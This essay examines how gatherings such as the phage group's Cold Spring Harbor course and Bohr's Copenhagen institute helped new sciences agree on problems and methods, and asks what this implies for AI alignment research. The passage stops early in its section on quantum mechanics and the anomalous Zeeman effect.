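# How residential communities and intensive courses helped new sciences agree on problems and methods, and what this means for AI alignment research

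## What it means for a science to lack a paradigm

Some sciences spend their first years without agreement on which problems matter, how to study them, or what would count as an answer. Molecular biology, quantum physics, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), artificial intelligence and behavioural economics each went through such a period in the twentieth century. In each, a small group of researchers met, lived or trained together, some for days and some for years, and participants and historians have often credited those gatherings when agreement came. Did living and training together help these sciences agree, and did it lead them to agree on the right things?

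Many researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend, think their field lacks a paradigm, though others dispute this. That is why they ask how earlier sciences came to agree on problems and methods. *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers' account of a month-long residential seminar for thirty people, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" and warns that pressure for quick results pushes newcomers into accepting one framing of the problem too early. Some researchers are already acting on the belief that working close together helps. The founders of a new alignment organisation, for example, argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that science moves fastest when very talented researchers share a building and talk regularly.

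### Before and after a paradigm

The idea of a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced it to a year he spent in 1958–59 among social scientists at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California. He noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, yet they seldom fought over them, which he explained by saying that they shared paradigms. A paradigm is a body of exemplary solved problems, methods and standards that researchers in a field share and build on. The achievement at its core has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of people away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

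A pre-paradigmatic field has no paradigm that everyone accepts. Kuhn's most detailed example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the charge that comes from rubbing as the basic phenomena. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction. Another group thought repulsion was as basic as attraction, but could explain conduction no better. A third group pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors, which helped explain conduction but left a number of attractions and repulsions unexplained. Most of these experimenters read one another's work, and all of them did experiments.

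Early researchers on electricity had no agreed theory, so they also had no agreed idea of which facts were worth collecting. Almost none of their compilations mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The compilers thought the bounce was a mechanical accident, but later researchers recognised it as electrical repulsion, one of the central facts about electricity. Writers on optics before Newton had a similar problem. They could take nothing for granted, so each had to rebuild the field from its foundations. They chose supporting observations more or less freely, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to describe light.

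The study of electricity changed when Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Several believers in the electric fluid had tried to bottle it, and at least two investigators independently arrived at the jar in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation was the best argument for his theory, which won over the next generation even though it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. By Kuhn's dating, electricians stopped arguing about foundations some time between 1740 and 1780. They found few new sorts of electrical phenomena in those decades, but they studied the known ones far more closely. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, assuming that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, built an instrument and used it to measure the force between point charges. People who had tried ordinary pan balances had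 found no consistent regularity.

A field's social life changes at the same time. Researchers write short articles for colleagues and leave first principles to textbooks. They found specialist journals and societies and claim a place in the curriculum. They also stop listening to holdouts. Franklin recalled that Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent in the mid-eighteenth century, lived to be the last of his sect except for one pupil.

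Kuhn himself thought this picture too neat. In his preface he called the line between the two periods "much too schematic", and in a 1969 postscript he accepted that the early schools have paradigms too. He argued that a mature science has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, offers clues to solving them, and more or less guarantees that a clever researcher will succeed. This matters for course design because newcomers to an unsettled field are trained in one school. A course can therefore produce graduates who agree with each other and still leave the field as divided as before.

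### Why being in one place might matter

Kuhn admitted that a science's transition to maturity deserved a fuller discussion than he had given it. Two other writers, both with long laboratory experience, come closer to explaining how a group makes that transition.

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, published a book in 1935 that Kuhn later credited with anticipating many of his own ideas. Its main concept is the thought collective, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* defines as a community of people who exchange ideas or keep up intellectual contact. Such a group develops its own mood and, in time, a "thought style", a shared readiness to notice certain things and judge them in certain ways. Fleck thought that a group's ideas develop largely through misunderstanding. Each person who takes up an idea attaches slightly different associations to it and passes it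 on altered, until the group holds a view that no member intended and nobody can trace to one person. Newcomers join through a kind of initiation, in which the group teaches them to see what matters. A layperson without this training could describe a laboratory experiment at great length and miss everything important in it.

Fleck's main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. Public dread of the disease and the German government's wish to outdo other nations put teams of researchers to work on the test and kept them working on it. The test they ended up with had nothing to do with the old notion of "syphilitic blood" they had started from. The drawback, in Fleck's view, is that once a style dominates, other lines of development close. He believed that if enough researchers had backed a rival candidate for the cause of syphilis, medicine would have reached a different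 and equally harmonious body of knowledge. This is hard to test because it concerns a history that never happened. Fleck also made a more modest claim that does not depend on it, that thought collectives can err or give in to outside pressure, with potentially disastrous results (Löwy, 2016).

A thought collective can form in a single conversation or last for generations, so Fleck's theory does not strictly require people to live together. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave a more direct reason for working side by side. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but these are useless until the students have practised applying them at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to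 place a new insect among the 800,000 species then known. Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is skill that is hard to pass on in writing and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. Kuhn said something similar about physics students, who learn what Newton's second law means by working through problems with pendulums and inclined planes.

A drawback of apprenticeship, which *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* draws from Polanyi's own account, is that learning by example means submitting to authority. The apprentice picks up rules that the master has never stated and may not know, so bad habits are passed on as easily as good ones.

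The best evidence that tacit knowledge affects research comes from a study of a laser. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) followed a new type of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Although much had already been published about the laser, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who already had one running, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. In a *Q&A* with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the visitors learned. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to fire. People who had been to another laboratory knew to build a metal frame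 that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

This is good evidence for personal contact and weaker evidence for living together. Of the twelve links through which the technique spread, only four involved a person moving for any length of time. Some of the missing knowledge was also easy to state, but rivals withheld it. One scientist told Collins that he answered visitors' questions truthfully but never told "the whole truth". Each laboratory could also tell when it had learned the skill, because its laser worked. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field often cannot tell whether they have succeeded, because they have not agreed on what success would look like. In a later case, Western laboratories needed about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the "quality factor" of sapphire (a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away). *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*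 (Collins, 2000) attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge and stresses the role of personal contact and trust.

### Three kinds of success

A field has productive consensus when its members agree on problems, methods and what counts as a result, so that different groups can build on one another's work. They don't need to agree on theory. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked, but he could still build one and show others how. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids, where Franklin had said one. Electricians disagreed about this for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could separate the two versions, and both camps went on using the same results. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared the rules of combining weights that came out of John Dalton's atomic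 theory while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

A research community can succeed in some ways and fail in others. Its members may come to share methods. They may found a lasting discipline, with journals, posts and students. They may also arrive at a correct theory, meaning one that holds up against evidence its founders did not have. Ptolemy's astronomy had the first two for well over a thousand years. Its practitioners learned from one book, the *Almagest*, and computed the positions of the planets by common techniques, but their theory wrongly put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe.

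Kuhn would have objected to the test of correctness. He measured progress by the number and precision of the problems a field solves, and he suggested giving up the idea that each new paradigm brings scientists closer to the truth. But that view makes it hard to say that a science agreed on the wrong thing, which is the worry about communities that agree fast. Kuhn is more helpful when he quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." A definite theory, even a false one, directs people to experiments that may show that it is false. This is the best argument for early agreement, but it holds only while researchers remain free to act on the results. They lose some of that freedom under lock-in, when training, jobs, funding or reputation keep them using a framing of the problem that they would have reconsidered on the evidence alone.

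### Choosing the cases

The historical gatherings took several forms. At Niels Bohr's research institute in Copenhagen, visiting fellows worked alongside a permanent host. The phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, and behavioural economists later held summer institutes for young researchers. The Macy conferences on cybernetics were a series of short meetings between 1946 and 1953. The Dartmouth project on artificial intelligence was a single summer workshop in 1956. If Polanyi was right, what people can learn from a gathering should depend on its form. A long stay or a laboratory course gives them time to pick up a skill from someone who has it, whereas a few days of talk mostly give them new ideas and acquaintances.

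To compare such different things fairly, one needs the same facts about each:

- who paid, and who chose the participants;
- how many came, for how long, and how many of them were newcomers;
- whether they did research together or only discussed it;
- whether they had a shared test object, meaning an organism, system or task that many groups agree to study so that they can compare results;
- whether a rival centre, with its own money and methods, was working on the same questions;
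- what they agreed on and when, and how much of it they had agreed on before they met.

Copenhagen and Cold Spring Harbor come to mind because they are famous, and they are famous because the science went well. Choosing cases by their success can be badly misleading, as the political scientist Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars of economic development had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five governments kept tight control of organised labour, and concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on the repression of labour and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample,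 which included slow-growing countries, the figure was 7 per cent and the slope was slightly negative, because governments repressed labour about as often where growth was poor. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the hypothesis, since a comparison of two variables cannot do that, but the five successes alone were not evidence for it.

Summers spent together could easily seem to help found sciences only because historians study the successes, just as labour repression seemed to help economies grow when scholars studied only fast-growing countries. Most scientific workshops and courses lead to no new science, and few historians write about those. Geddes's remedy, a representative sample, is out of reach because nobody has a list of every such gathering. *Insights and Pitfalls* adds that arguments about selection bias in case studies often stall over how to define the outcome and what to compare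 the cases with. Treating shared methods, a lasting discipline and a correct theory as separate outcomes deals with the first difficulty. To deal with the second, a small set of cases has to include some that went badly, either because the participants never reached a working agreement or because they reached one too soon. The Macy conferences and the Dartmouth project therefore need as close a study as Bohr's institute. If people met for years and still founded no common science, then meeting was not enough, which successful cases alone could not show.

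## The phage group and the Cold Spring Harbor summer course, 1945–1970

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. One particle enters a bacterium, and half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about 200 more. This speed appealed to Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to study biology. He wanted to know how living things copy themselves, and phages seemed to do little else. The phage group, a loose network of researchers that formed around him, taught a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1945 to 1970. The course is probably the best-known case of intensive teaching helping to found a science.

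### Phage research around 1940

Others had studied phages for years before Delbrück took them up. Félix d'Herelle, a largely self-taught microbiologist, found them in 1915 while investigating a dysentery outbreak in a French garrison town, and he soon worked out how to count them. He mixed phages with bacteria and spread a diluted drop on nutrient jelly. The bacteria grew into a film dotted with small clear spots, or plaques, where the descendants of a single phage had destroyed the bacteria. Sankaran's *From plaques to pocks* (2026) recounts how Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian medical researcher, improved the method in the late 1920s. Burnet divided an infected culture among many capillary tubes, sampled ten at a time over several hours, and found that the number of phages rises in steps, one for each round of bursting cells.

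Researchers could count phages, but they did not agree on what a phage was. Jules Bordet, a Belgian authority on immunity, doubted that it was a virus at all, and his associate André Gratia kept up the dispute for years, mixing it with another about who had discovered the phenomenon. Laboratories also had no common material. Most worked on phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so when two laboratories reported different results, nobody could tell whether the virus, the bacterium or the technique was responsible.

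Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who later worked with the group, remembered the literature as a "mud-flat of conflicting reports, groundless speculations, and heated but pointless polemics". *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Delbrück, quotes this remark and Anderson's exception for three papers with Delbrück's name on them. In one of these, Delbrück and Emory Ellis, a Caltech researcher already working on phages, turned Burnet's steps into a standard experiment.

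When war kept Delbrück from returning to Berlin, he took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that half his time was free for biology. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was studying phages in New York, and they spent the summer of 1941 doing experiments together at Cold Spring Harbor.

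In their most important joint work, they studied the few bacteria that survive when phages destroy a culture and grow into colonies that resist the virus. Either contact with the phage had made a small proportion of cells resistant, or the resistant cells were mutants that had been there already. It looked impossible to tell which, because the only way to find a resistant cell was to expose it to phage. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, and comparing the number of survivors in each. If contact causes resistance, the counts should vary only by ordinary sampling error. If mutations happen at random while the cultures grow, the counts will vary widely, because an early mutation will leave many resistant descendants in one culture while another may have none.

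Luria wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a full mathematical theory two weeks later. The counts varied widely. Their 1943 paper gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as higher organisms do. That year they also got to know Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Delbrück joked that the three of them were two enemy aliens and "another misfit in society". They became the core of the phage group.

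### The phage treaty

Once the field grew beyond three people, letters were no longer enough to keep researchers' materials consistent. In 1944, Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Researchers agreed to concentrate on a shared set of seven phages, T1 to T7, that infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Delbrück also pressed for precisely standardised techniques.

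The choice of host affects how many phages an infected cell releases. In *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, Subedi and Barr (2021) found that T4 produced an average of about 190 new phages per cell in strain B and 109 in a close relative, strain K-12. Before the treaty, two careful laboratories using different strains could have published those figures and argued over which was right. Once everyone used strain B, a difference that large meant that someone had made a mistake or found something new.

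Agreement on materials also let one experiment build on another. In the summer of 1946 A. H. Doermann, Delbrück's only recruit at Vanderbilt, wanted to know whether finished phages are already present in an infected cell before it bursts. He had to break cells open early and count what came out, and he did it with tools that others had already made:

- He infected the bacteria with T5, which takes about 40 minutes to burst a cell, longer than any of the other six.
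- He inactivated the T5 particles that had not attached to a cell, using an antiserum that was already available.
- He added a large dose of T6, which can break cells open from outside.
- He counted the result on a mutant strain of bacteria that resists T6, so that only T5 could form plaques.

Cells that received T6 after 15 minutes yielded fewer than two T5 phages each, compared with about 14 after 20 minutes, about 74 after 25 minutes, and about 300 for cells left alone. The Long Island Biological Association (1946), which ran the Biological Laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, published Doermann's cautious conclusion that a cell contains few or no finished phages at 15 minutes and some by 30. If he had used a virus and bacterium that no one else worked on, he would have had to spend the summer making the tools for the experiment.

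The seven phages also turned out to be a lucky selection. T2, T4 and T6 are close relatives, while the other four differ widely from them and from one another. Delbrück had found that when two different phages infect the same bacterium, only one multiplies. In 1945 he noticed that this seemingly general rule fails when one phage is a mutant of the other. Because related phages can grow in the same cell, researchers could cross them and study viral genetics.

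### The summer course

The course began a year after the treaty, so it spread an agreement that a few people had already reached and taught newcomers how to take part in it. In the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945), the organisers explained that phage work had aroused some interest among biologists but that very few people knew its techniques well. Milislav Demerec, the laboratory's director, who had switched from studying fruit flies to bacteria and phages, provided the building. The organisers found students by mailing an outline to people they thought might be interested.

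The first course ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945, with Delbrück as instructor and two assistants. Students spent three half-days a week at the bench and three more working through their own results, and the course outline stated that they should plan no other work. It also listed an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The test would have been trivial for a physicist but was an unusual requirement for a biologist, and it made clear that students would be counting and calculating.

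In the first session students grew a stock of phage, watched a cloudy culture turn clear as its cells burst, counted the stock by its plaques, and isolated a new phage from faeces. They also set aside resistant bacteria, which they purified and tested over the following week. Next they sorted phages by the antisera that inactivate them and by the mutant bacteria that resist them. The fifth session introduced Delbrück's standard experiment, the one-step growth curve. Students infected a culture, diluted it so that new phages would rarely meet fresh cells, and plated samples at intervals. At first each infected cell gives one plaque, then the cells burst and the plaque count rises sharply. The time before the rise is the latent period, and the size of the rise gives the average yield per cell. For T4, Subedi and Barr measured a latent period of about 20 minutes and a yield of about 190 phages.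 In the last session students infected cells with two kinds of phage and observed the exclusion effect. Delbrück was starting to investigate that summer why the effect sometimes fails, so in three weeks the students had gone from basic plating to an unsolved problem.

Six people took the first course, and twelve took it in 1946. The second group had to work in pairs to save materials, and the Long Island Biological Association thought this helped greatly because the students taught each other. The standard of work was much higher than the year before, and Delbrück could add harder experiments. Pairing may be only part of the reason, since several of that year's students were also very well qualified. One of them, the bacteriologist Mark Adams, taught the course with Delbrück in 1947 and ran it in 1948.

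The 1947 course was full, with fifteen students, most of them advanced researchers. The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947) lists three physicists in the class: Leo Szilard, Aaron Novick and Philip Morrison. Szilard and Novick stayed on to try crossing the phages T2 and T4. Seymour Benzer, from a physics department, and Gunther Stent, from a chemistry department, enrolled in 1948, and both became leading phage researchers. Up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993).

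Every year several students stayed for more of the summer and did small research projects in the same building. James Watson, who never enrolled in the course, spent the summer of 1948 there as Luria's doctoral student, irradiating phages with X-rays. Twenty years later he was the laboratory's director, and in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968* (1968) he wrote that nearly everyone lived on the site except during the annual symposium, that junior students were as well housed and fed as distinguished guests, and that ideas that were fuzzy late in the evening came together over breakfast. Watson was trying to raise money for a new summer residence at the time, but by Polanyi's account of apprenticeship, the arrangement he described should help beginners, because it kept them near experienced people all day for weeks.

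The group also held meetings for people who already worked on phages. Eight came to the first, in Nashville in 1947. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor with the fourth, in 1950, and continued there every year until 1981, with hundreds of participants in all. In June 1953 the laboratory devoted its general symposium to viruses, and 272 scientists crowded into the new lecture hall (Cobb, 2013). The sociologist Nicholas Mullins later used this growth to illustrate the stages by which a scientific specialty forms.

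### Counting plaques and the Poisson rule

The admission test was for calculations like the following. Suppose a student dilutes a phage stock ten million times, spreads a tenth of a millilitre on a plate of bacteria, and counts 100 plaques the next day. The original stock then held about 100 × 10 × 10,000,000, or ten billion, phages per millilitre. Chance alone makes a count of 100 uncertain by about its square root, which is 10, so the estimate is uncertain by about 10 per cent.

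The student now mixes 100 million of these phages with 100 million bacteria. That is an average of one phage per cell, but the phages land at random, so some cells receive several and others none. With N bacteria, a given phage misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/N. If there are m phages per cell, all mN of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^(mN), which for large N is very nearly e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. More generally, the Poisson distribution gives the fraction of cells that receive exactly k phages as m^k e^(−m)/k!.

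| Phages per cell (m) | Cells with none | Cells with exactly one | Cells with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 96.0% |

At one phage per cell, about 37 million of the 100 million bacteria escape infection. Several of the course's experiments depended on choosing m well. To study what a single phage does, a student would use about one phage for every ten cells. Most cells stay uninfected, but 95 per cent of the infected ones contain exactly one phage. To study several phages in one cell, an average of five per cell is enough.

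The rule also works in reverse, so it can check the plaque count. Suppose the count implies one phage per cell, so the student expects 37 per cent of the cells to survive, but only 20 per cent do. Since e^(−1.6) is about 0.20, the culture must have received about 1.6 active phages per cell, and the plaque count detected only about 60 per cent of them. This conclusion holds only if every phage attaches to a cell and all the cells are equally easy to infect, so students also had to learn the conditions that make this roughly true.

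Two laboratories could go through such a calculation together and find the step on which they disagreed. They had to agree only on the counting, because the arithmetic didn't depend on what they thought a phage was made of.

### What the recruitment figures show

The National Academy of Sciences gives the usual figures for the course's influence. Well over 400 people took the 26 courses. Of about 130 who took the first ten, at least 30, or nearly one in four, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high proportion for three weeks of teaching, though the teaching may not have been the cause.

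There are good reasons to doubt that the course was the whole cause. People who give up three weeks of summer to learn about phages are already interested in them. Of the 47 students in the first four years, 30 were active researchers with doctorates (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1948). Some already worked on the heredity of microbes. Albert Kelner, who took the course in 1947, had spent the previous summer producing mutant microbes with X-rays in the same laboratory. If the figure of 30 recruits includes people like Kelner, the course does not explain why they chose the field. The memoir infers only that the students' initial interest "must at least have been confirmed".

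A fair test would need a comparison group, such as applicants turned away because the course was full. The closer the share of them who went into phage research or bacterial genetics was to one in five, the fewer careers the course would have changed. The figures also don't show how the course affected the other hundred or so students, who may have taken the methods back to their own fields. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the phage course and its successors with the wide adoption of new experimental methods, which the laboratory manuals that grew out of the courses spread further.

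Delbrück's later work offers a rough comparison. In the early 1950s he turned to the fungus *Phycomyces*, hoping to learn how living things sense their surroundings by studying how it bends towards light. From 1965 he held eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, which more than 100 people attended in all. Each lasted about two months, much longer than the phage course. Although the leader and the place were the same, *Phycomyces* research has remained a small specialty. The two cases differ in many ways, including the difficulty of the problem, but the comparison suggests that the choice of phages, which are cheap to work with, reproduce quickly and are easy to count, contributed a lot to the earlier success.

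### Lysogeny and the Pasteur Institute

One student saw a danger in the treaty during the first summer. Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student in chemistry, tried to study a new phage that the class had isolated from faeces. It formed no plaques if the jelly was a little too thin, unless she doubled the nutrients, and for a long time she could not get it to clear a liquid culture. In her summary in the Long Island Biological Association's report, she pointed out that the common laboratory phages may be easy to handle only because researchers throw out the "difficult" ones early. Researchers who study only convenient viruses may come to believe that all viruses behave like them.

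The seven treaty phages are all virulent, which means that they cannot reproduce without destroying the host cell. Hershey and Dove's *Introduction to Lambda* contrasts them with temperate phages, which can also burst a cell but can instead multiply together with their host, a state called lysogeny. A culture of lysogenic bacteria looks healthy. Occasionally a cell bursts and releases phages, but its neighbours are immune to them, so an observer notices the phages only by adding a sensitive strain.

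Bacteriologists had been reporting lysogenic strains since the 1920s, but Delbrück did not believe them. He suspected that the cultures were contaminated with a few phages from outside, which kept infecting the occasional susceptible cell. Such a culture would go on producing virus without any cell carrying it in dormant form. The objection was reasonable, because the two explanations look much alike in a flask. But Delbrück could not have settled the matter with his own materials, since the T phages do not lie dormant in strain B. Giuseppe Bertani, who isolated several temperate phages himself, later argued in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* (2004) that restricting materials, techniques and names helps laboratories and generations of scientists work together, but that in excess it stifles new areas and delays some discoveries.

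The answer came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, where Eugène and Élisabeth Wollman had studied lysogeny through the 1930s. The Germans later deported them to Auschwitz, where they died. André Lwoff, who headed the institute's department of microbial physiology, met the phage group at the Cold Spring Harbor symposium of 1946 and recalled that he "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he never took the course. When he began work on lysogeny in about 1949, he chose *Bacillus megaterium*, a bacterium large enough to handle one cell at a time, instead of working with *E. coli* and the T phages.

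Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann placed a single lysogenic bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid under the microscope. Each time it divided, they removed one of the two cells and some of the liquid for testing. Through nineteen divisions they found no free phage in the liquid, yet the descendants were still lysogenic. Contamination could not explain this, because the liquid contained no virus to reinfect the cells. On the rare occasions when a cell burst, many phages appeared in its drop at once. The bacteria had to be passing on something that could turn into a virus, which Lwoff called a prophage.

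Lwoff and his colleagues next looked for what activates the dormant phage. *Lysogenic Induction* describes how they tried to increase the output of phage and first succeeded in 1950, using ultraviolet light. After a dose of it, the whole culture burst and released hundreds of phages per cell. Sceptics could now produce the effect whenever they liked. Soon afterwards researchers found that *E. coli* K-12, a strain widely used in genetics, had been carrying a temperate phage, which they named lambda. In 1951 Delbrück, who had once doubted that bacteria could carry dormant phage, and the Swiss physicist Jean Weigle showed in Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech that ultraviolet light activates lambda too.

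The treaty delayed the group's own work on lysogeny by some years, and would probably have delayed it longer if everyone had agreed to it. Lwoff could work independently because he had his own institute, his own organism and a local tradition of taking lysogeny seriously. Caltech and the Pasteur Institute were rivals on this question, but their members knew each other well. The Wollmans' son Élie worked at Caltech in Delbrück's early years there, and many Americans later spent time in Paris. The National Academy of Sciences calls Caltech the phage group's "Vatican" and the Pasteur Institute its European counterpart. The comparison fits the movement of researchers between the two, although on lysogeny the Paris researchers corrected those at Caltech.

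The course also departed from the treaty. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recorded that lambda was the main object of study when the course was taught for the twenty-fourth time, in 1968, and that a visitor from the Pasteur Institute gave a seminar on it called "The Paris View". By then, research on lambda had helped François Jacob and Jacques Monod, also at the Pasteur Institute, explain how cells switch genes on and off.

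### Biochemistry and the search for new physics

Delbrück had little interest in biochemistry. He would put a known number of phages into a culture, count how many came out, and infer what must have happened in between. None of the nine sessions in the first course included a chemical analysis of a phage. Skipping the chemistry helped the group move fast, but it left them poorly equipped to judge what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery's team at the Rockefeller Institute reported that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Rollin Hotchkiss and Harriet Taylor, both from that institute, took the phage course in 1945 and 1946, so people at Cold Spring Harbor knew of the result. Most phage researchers gave DNA little weight until 1952, when Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to show that an infecting phage injects mainly DNA and leaves most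 of its protein outside.

The course was more open than its founder on this point. Five of the twelve students in 1946 came from biochemistry departments, and some of them used the group's phages and counting methods to begin answering chemical questions he had left open. One was Seymour Cohen, of the University of Pennsylvania, who measured how infected bacteria make DNA. In 1947 Adams and a colleague, Efraim Racker, studied the same process by measuring the absorption of ultraviolet light. The Long Island Biological Association reported that they found nucleic acid production stopped for five to ten minutes after infection and then continued at a steady rate, which agreed with Cohen's results. The next summer Cohen and Doermann studied cells infected with a mutant of T4. Their figures, published by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, show that the cells began making DNA 10 to 12 minutes after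 infection and that the first complete viruses appeared inside them at 17 to 18 minutes.

Delbrück's largest ambition was for biologists to study reproduction closely enough to find a paradox that known physics could not resolve, and through it a new principle. They found no such paradox. His hope drew on a suggestion that Niels Bohr, under whom he had studied, made in 1932. Bohr thought life might require its own kind of description alongside physics, much as light has to be described both as a wave and as a stream of particles. *What Is Life?* (1944), by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, spread a similar hope and probably drew a good number of physicists into phage research. When Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix in 1953, ordinary chemistry was enough to suggest how a gene is copied, because each strand of DNA can serve as a pattern for the other.

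The phage group therefore reached a productive consensus even though its leader, Delbrück, was wrong about where the work would end. His mistake did little harm because the shared methods did not depend on it. He was demanding about evidence in any case. He attended one Macy conference on cybernetics and did not return, and Watson remembered him insisting at Caltech seminars that results should fit "some form of pretty hypothesis". His taste for simple, general explanations helped him with the T phages but may have made lysogeny harder for him to accept.

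### Who founded molecular biology

Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. In 1966 John Cairns, Stent and Watson edited *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a volume of recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Anderson's remark about the mud-flat, Lwoff's memory of his enthusiasm and Watson's account of the seminars all come from that book. Its contributors wrote as friends, two decades or more after the events, when they knew which experiments had mattered.

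The title annoyed people who had worked elsewhere. John Kendrew, a British chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of a protein, objected in a 1967 review that the book left out a second school. Its members, most of them in Britain, used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules and owed little to Delbrück. Historians have since gone further and argued that such volumes helped molecular biologists create a founding story for their young discipline. Sankaran complains that histories of phages have focused on molecular biology for so long that readers forget phages ever had any other role. Doctors had been using them against dysentery and cholera, and to tell bacterial strains apart, well before Delbrück began working on them. In the 1930s Burnet adapted plaque counting to influenza virus grown in hens' eggs, which was crucial to developing the first successful influenza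 vaccines.

The phage group has a strong claim to have founded the genetics of bacteria and phages as a quantitative science with common materials, and the course clearly helped to spread it. Maloy goes further, writing that the Cold Spring Harbor courses spun off "the new field of Molecular Biology" in a process that epitomises Kuhn's idea of a scientific revolution. That statement, from an overview for a collection of laboratory protocols that Cold Spring Harbor itself publishes, claims more than the evidence supports, because molecular biology as a whole had several sources. Watson brought the phage group's questions to Cambridge, but he and Crick needed X-ray photographs from King's College London and chemical measurements of DNA by Erwin Chargaff in New York to find the double helix. In 1961 Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues used mutants of T4, one of the treaty phages, to show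 that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time. In the same year Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, working outside the phage group at the National Institutes of Health, used biochemistry to identify the first word of the code.

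## Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen and quantum mechanics

Niels Bohr opened his Institute for Theoretical Physics in Copenhagen in 1921. Unlike newcomers to the phage course, who learned methods that its founders had already worked out, the young physicists who went to Copenhagen in the 1920s had no such methods to learn, because the atomic theory they had trained in was failing. By the end of 1927, Bohr, his visitors, and colleagues in several other cities had replaced that theory with quantum mechanics, which physicists still use. Most of them also came to share a view of what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but the evidence for that view was much weaker, and physicists have since reopened the question.

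### The anomalous Zeeman effect

In Bohr's model of 1913, the electron in an atom can follow only certain orbits. When it jumps to a lower orbit, the atom emits light whose frequency equals the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h. The model gave the right frequencies for hydrogen and for ionised helium, which also has a single electron. Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich generalised the model by calculating the orbits with ordinary mechanics, then keeping only those for which the momentum, added up along the orbit, equals a whole number times h. Physicists now call this mixture of ordinary mechanics and quantum rules the old quantum theory.

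The recipe failed for many atoms in a magnetic field. A magnet splits the spectral lines of a glowing gas, as Pieter Zeeman discovered in 1896. In the "normal" Zeeman effect, one line becomes three, with the new lines equally spaced on either side of the original. Both classical physics and the old quantum theory could explain this. But many lines split differently. Sodium's yellow light, for example, consists of two lines close together. In a weak field, one splits into four and the other into six, and no line remains at either original position. If the normal spacing is 1, the four lines lie 2/3 and 4/3 on either side of the original. *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) recounts that neither theory could explain this anomalous effect, which Alfred Cornu first observed in 1897.

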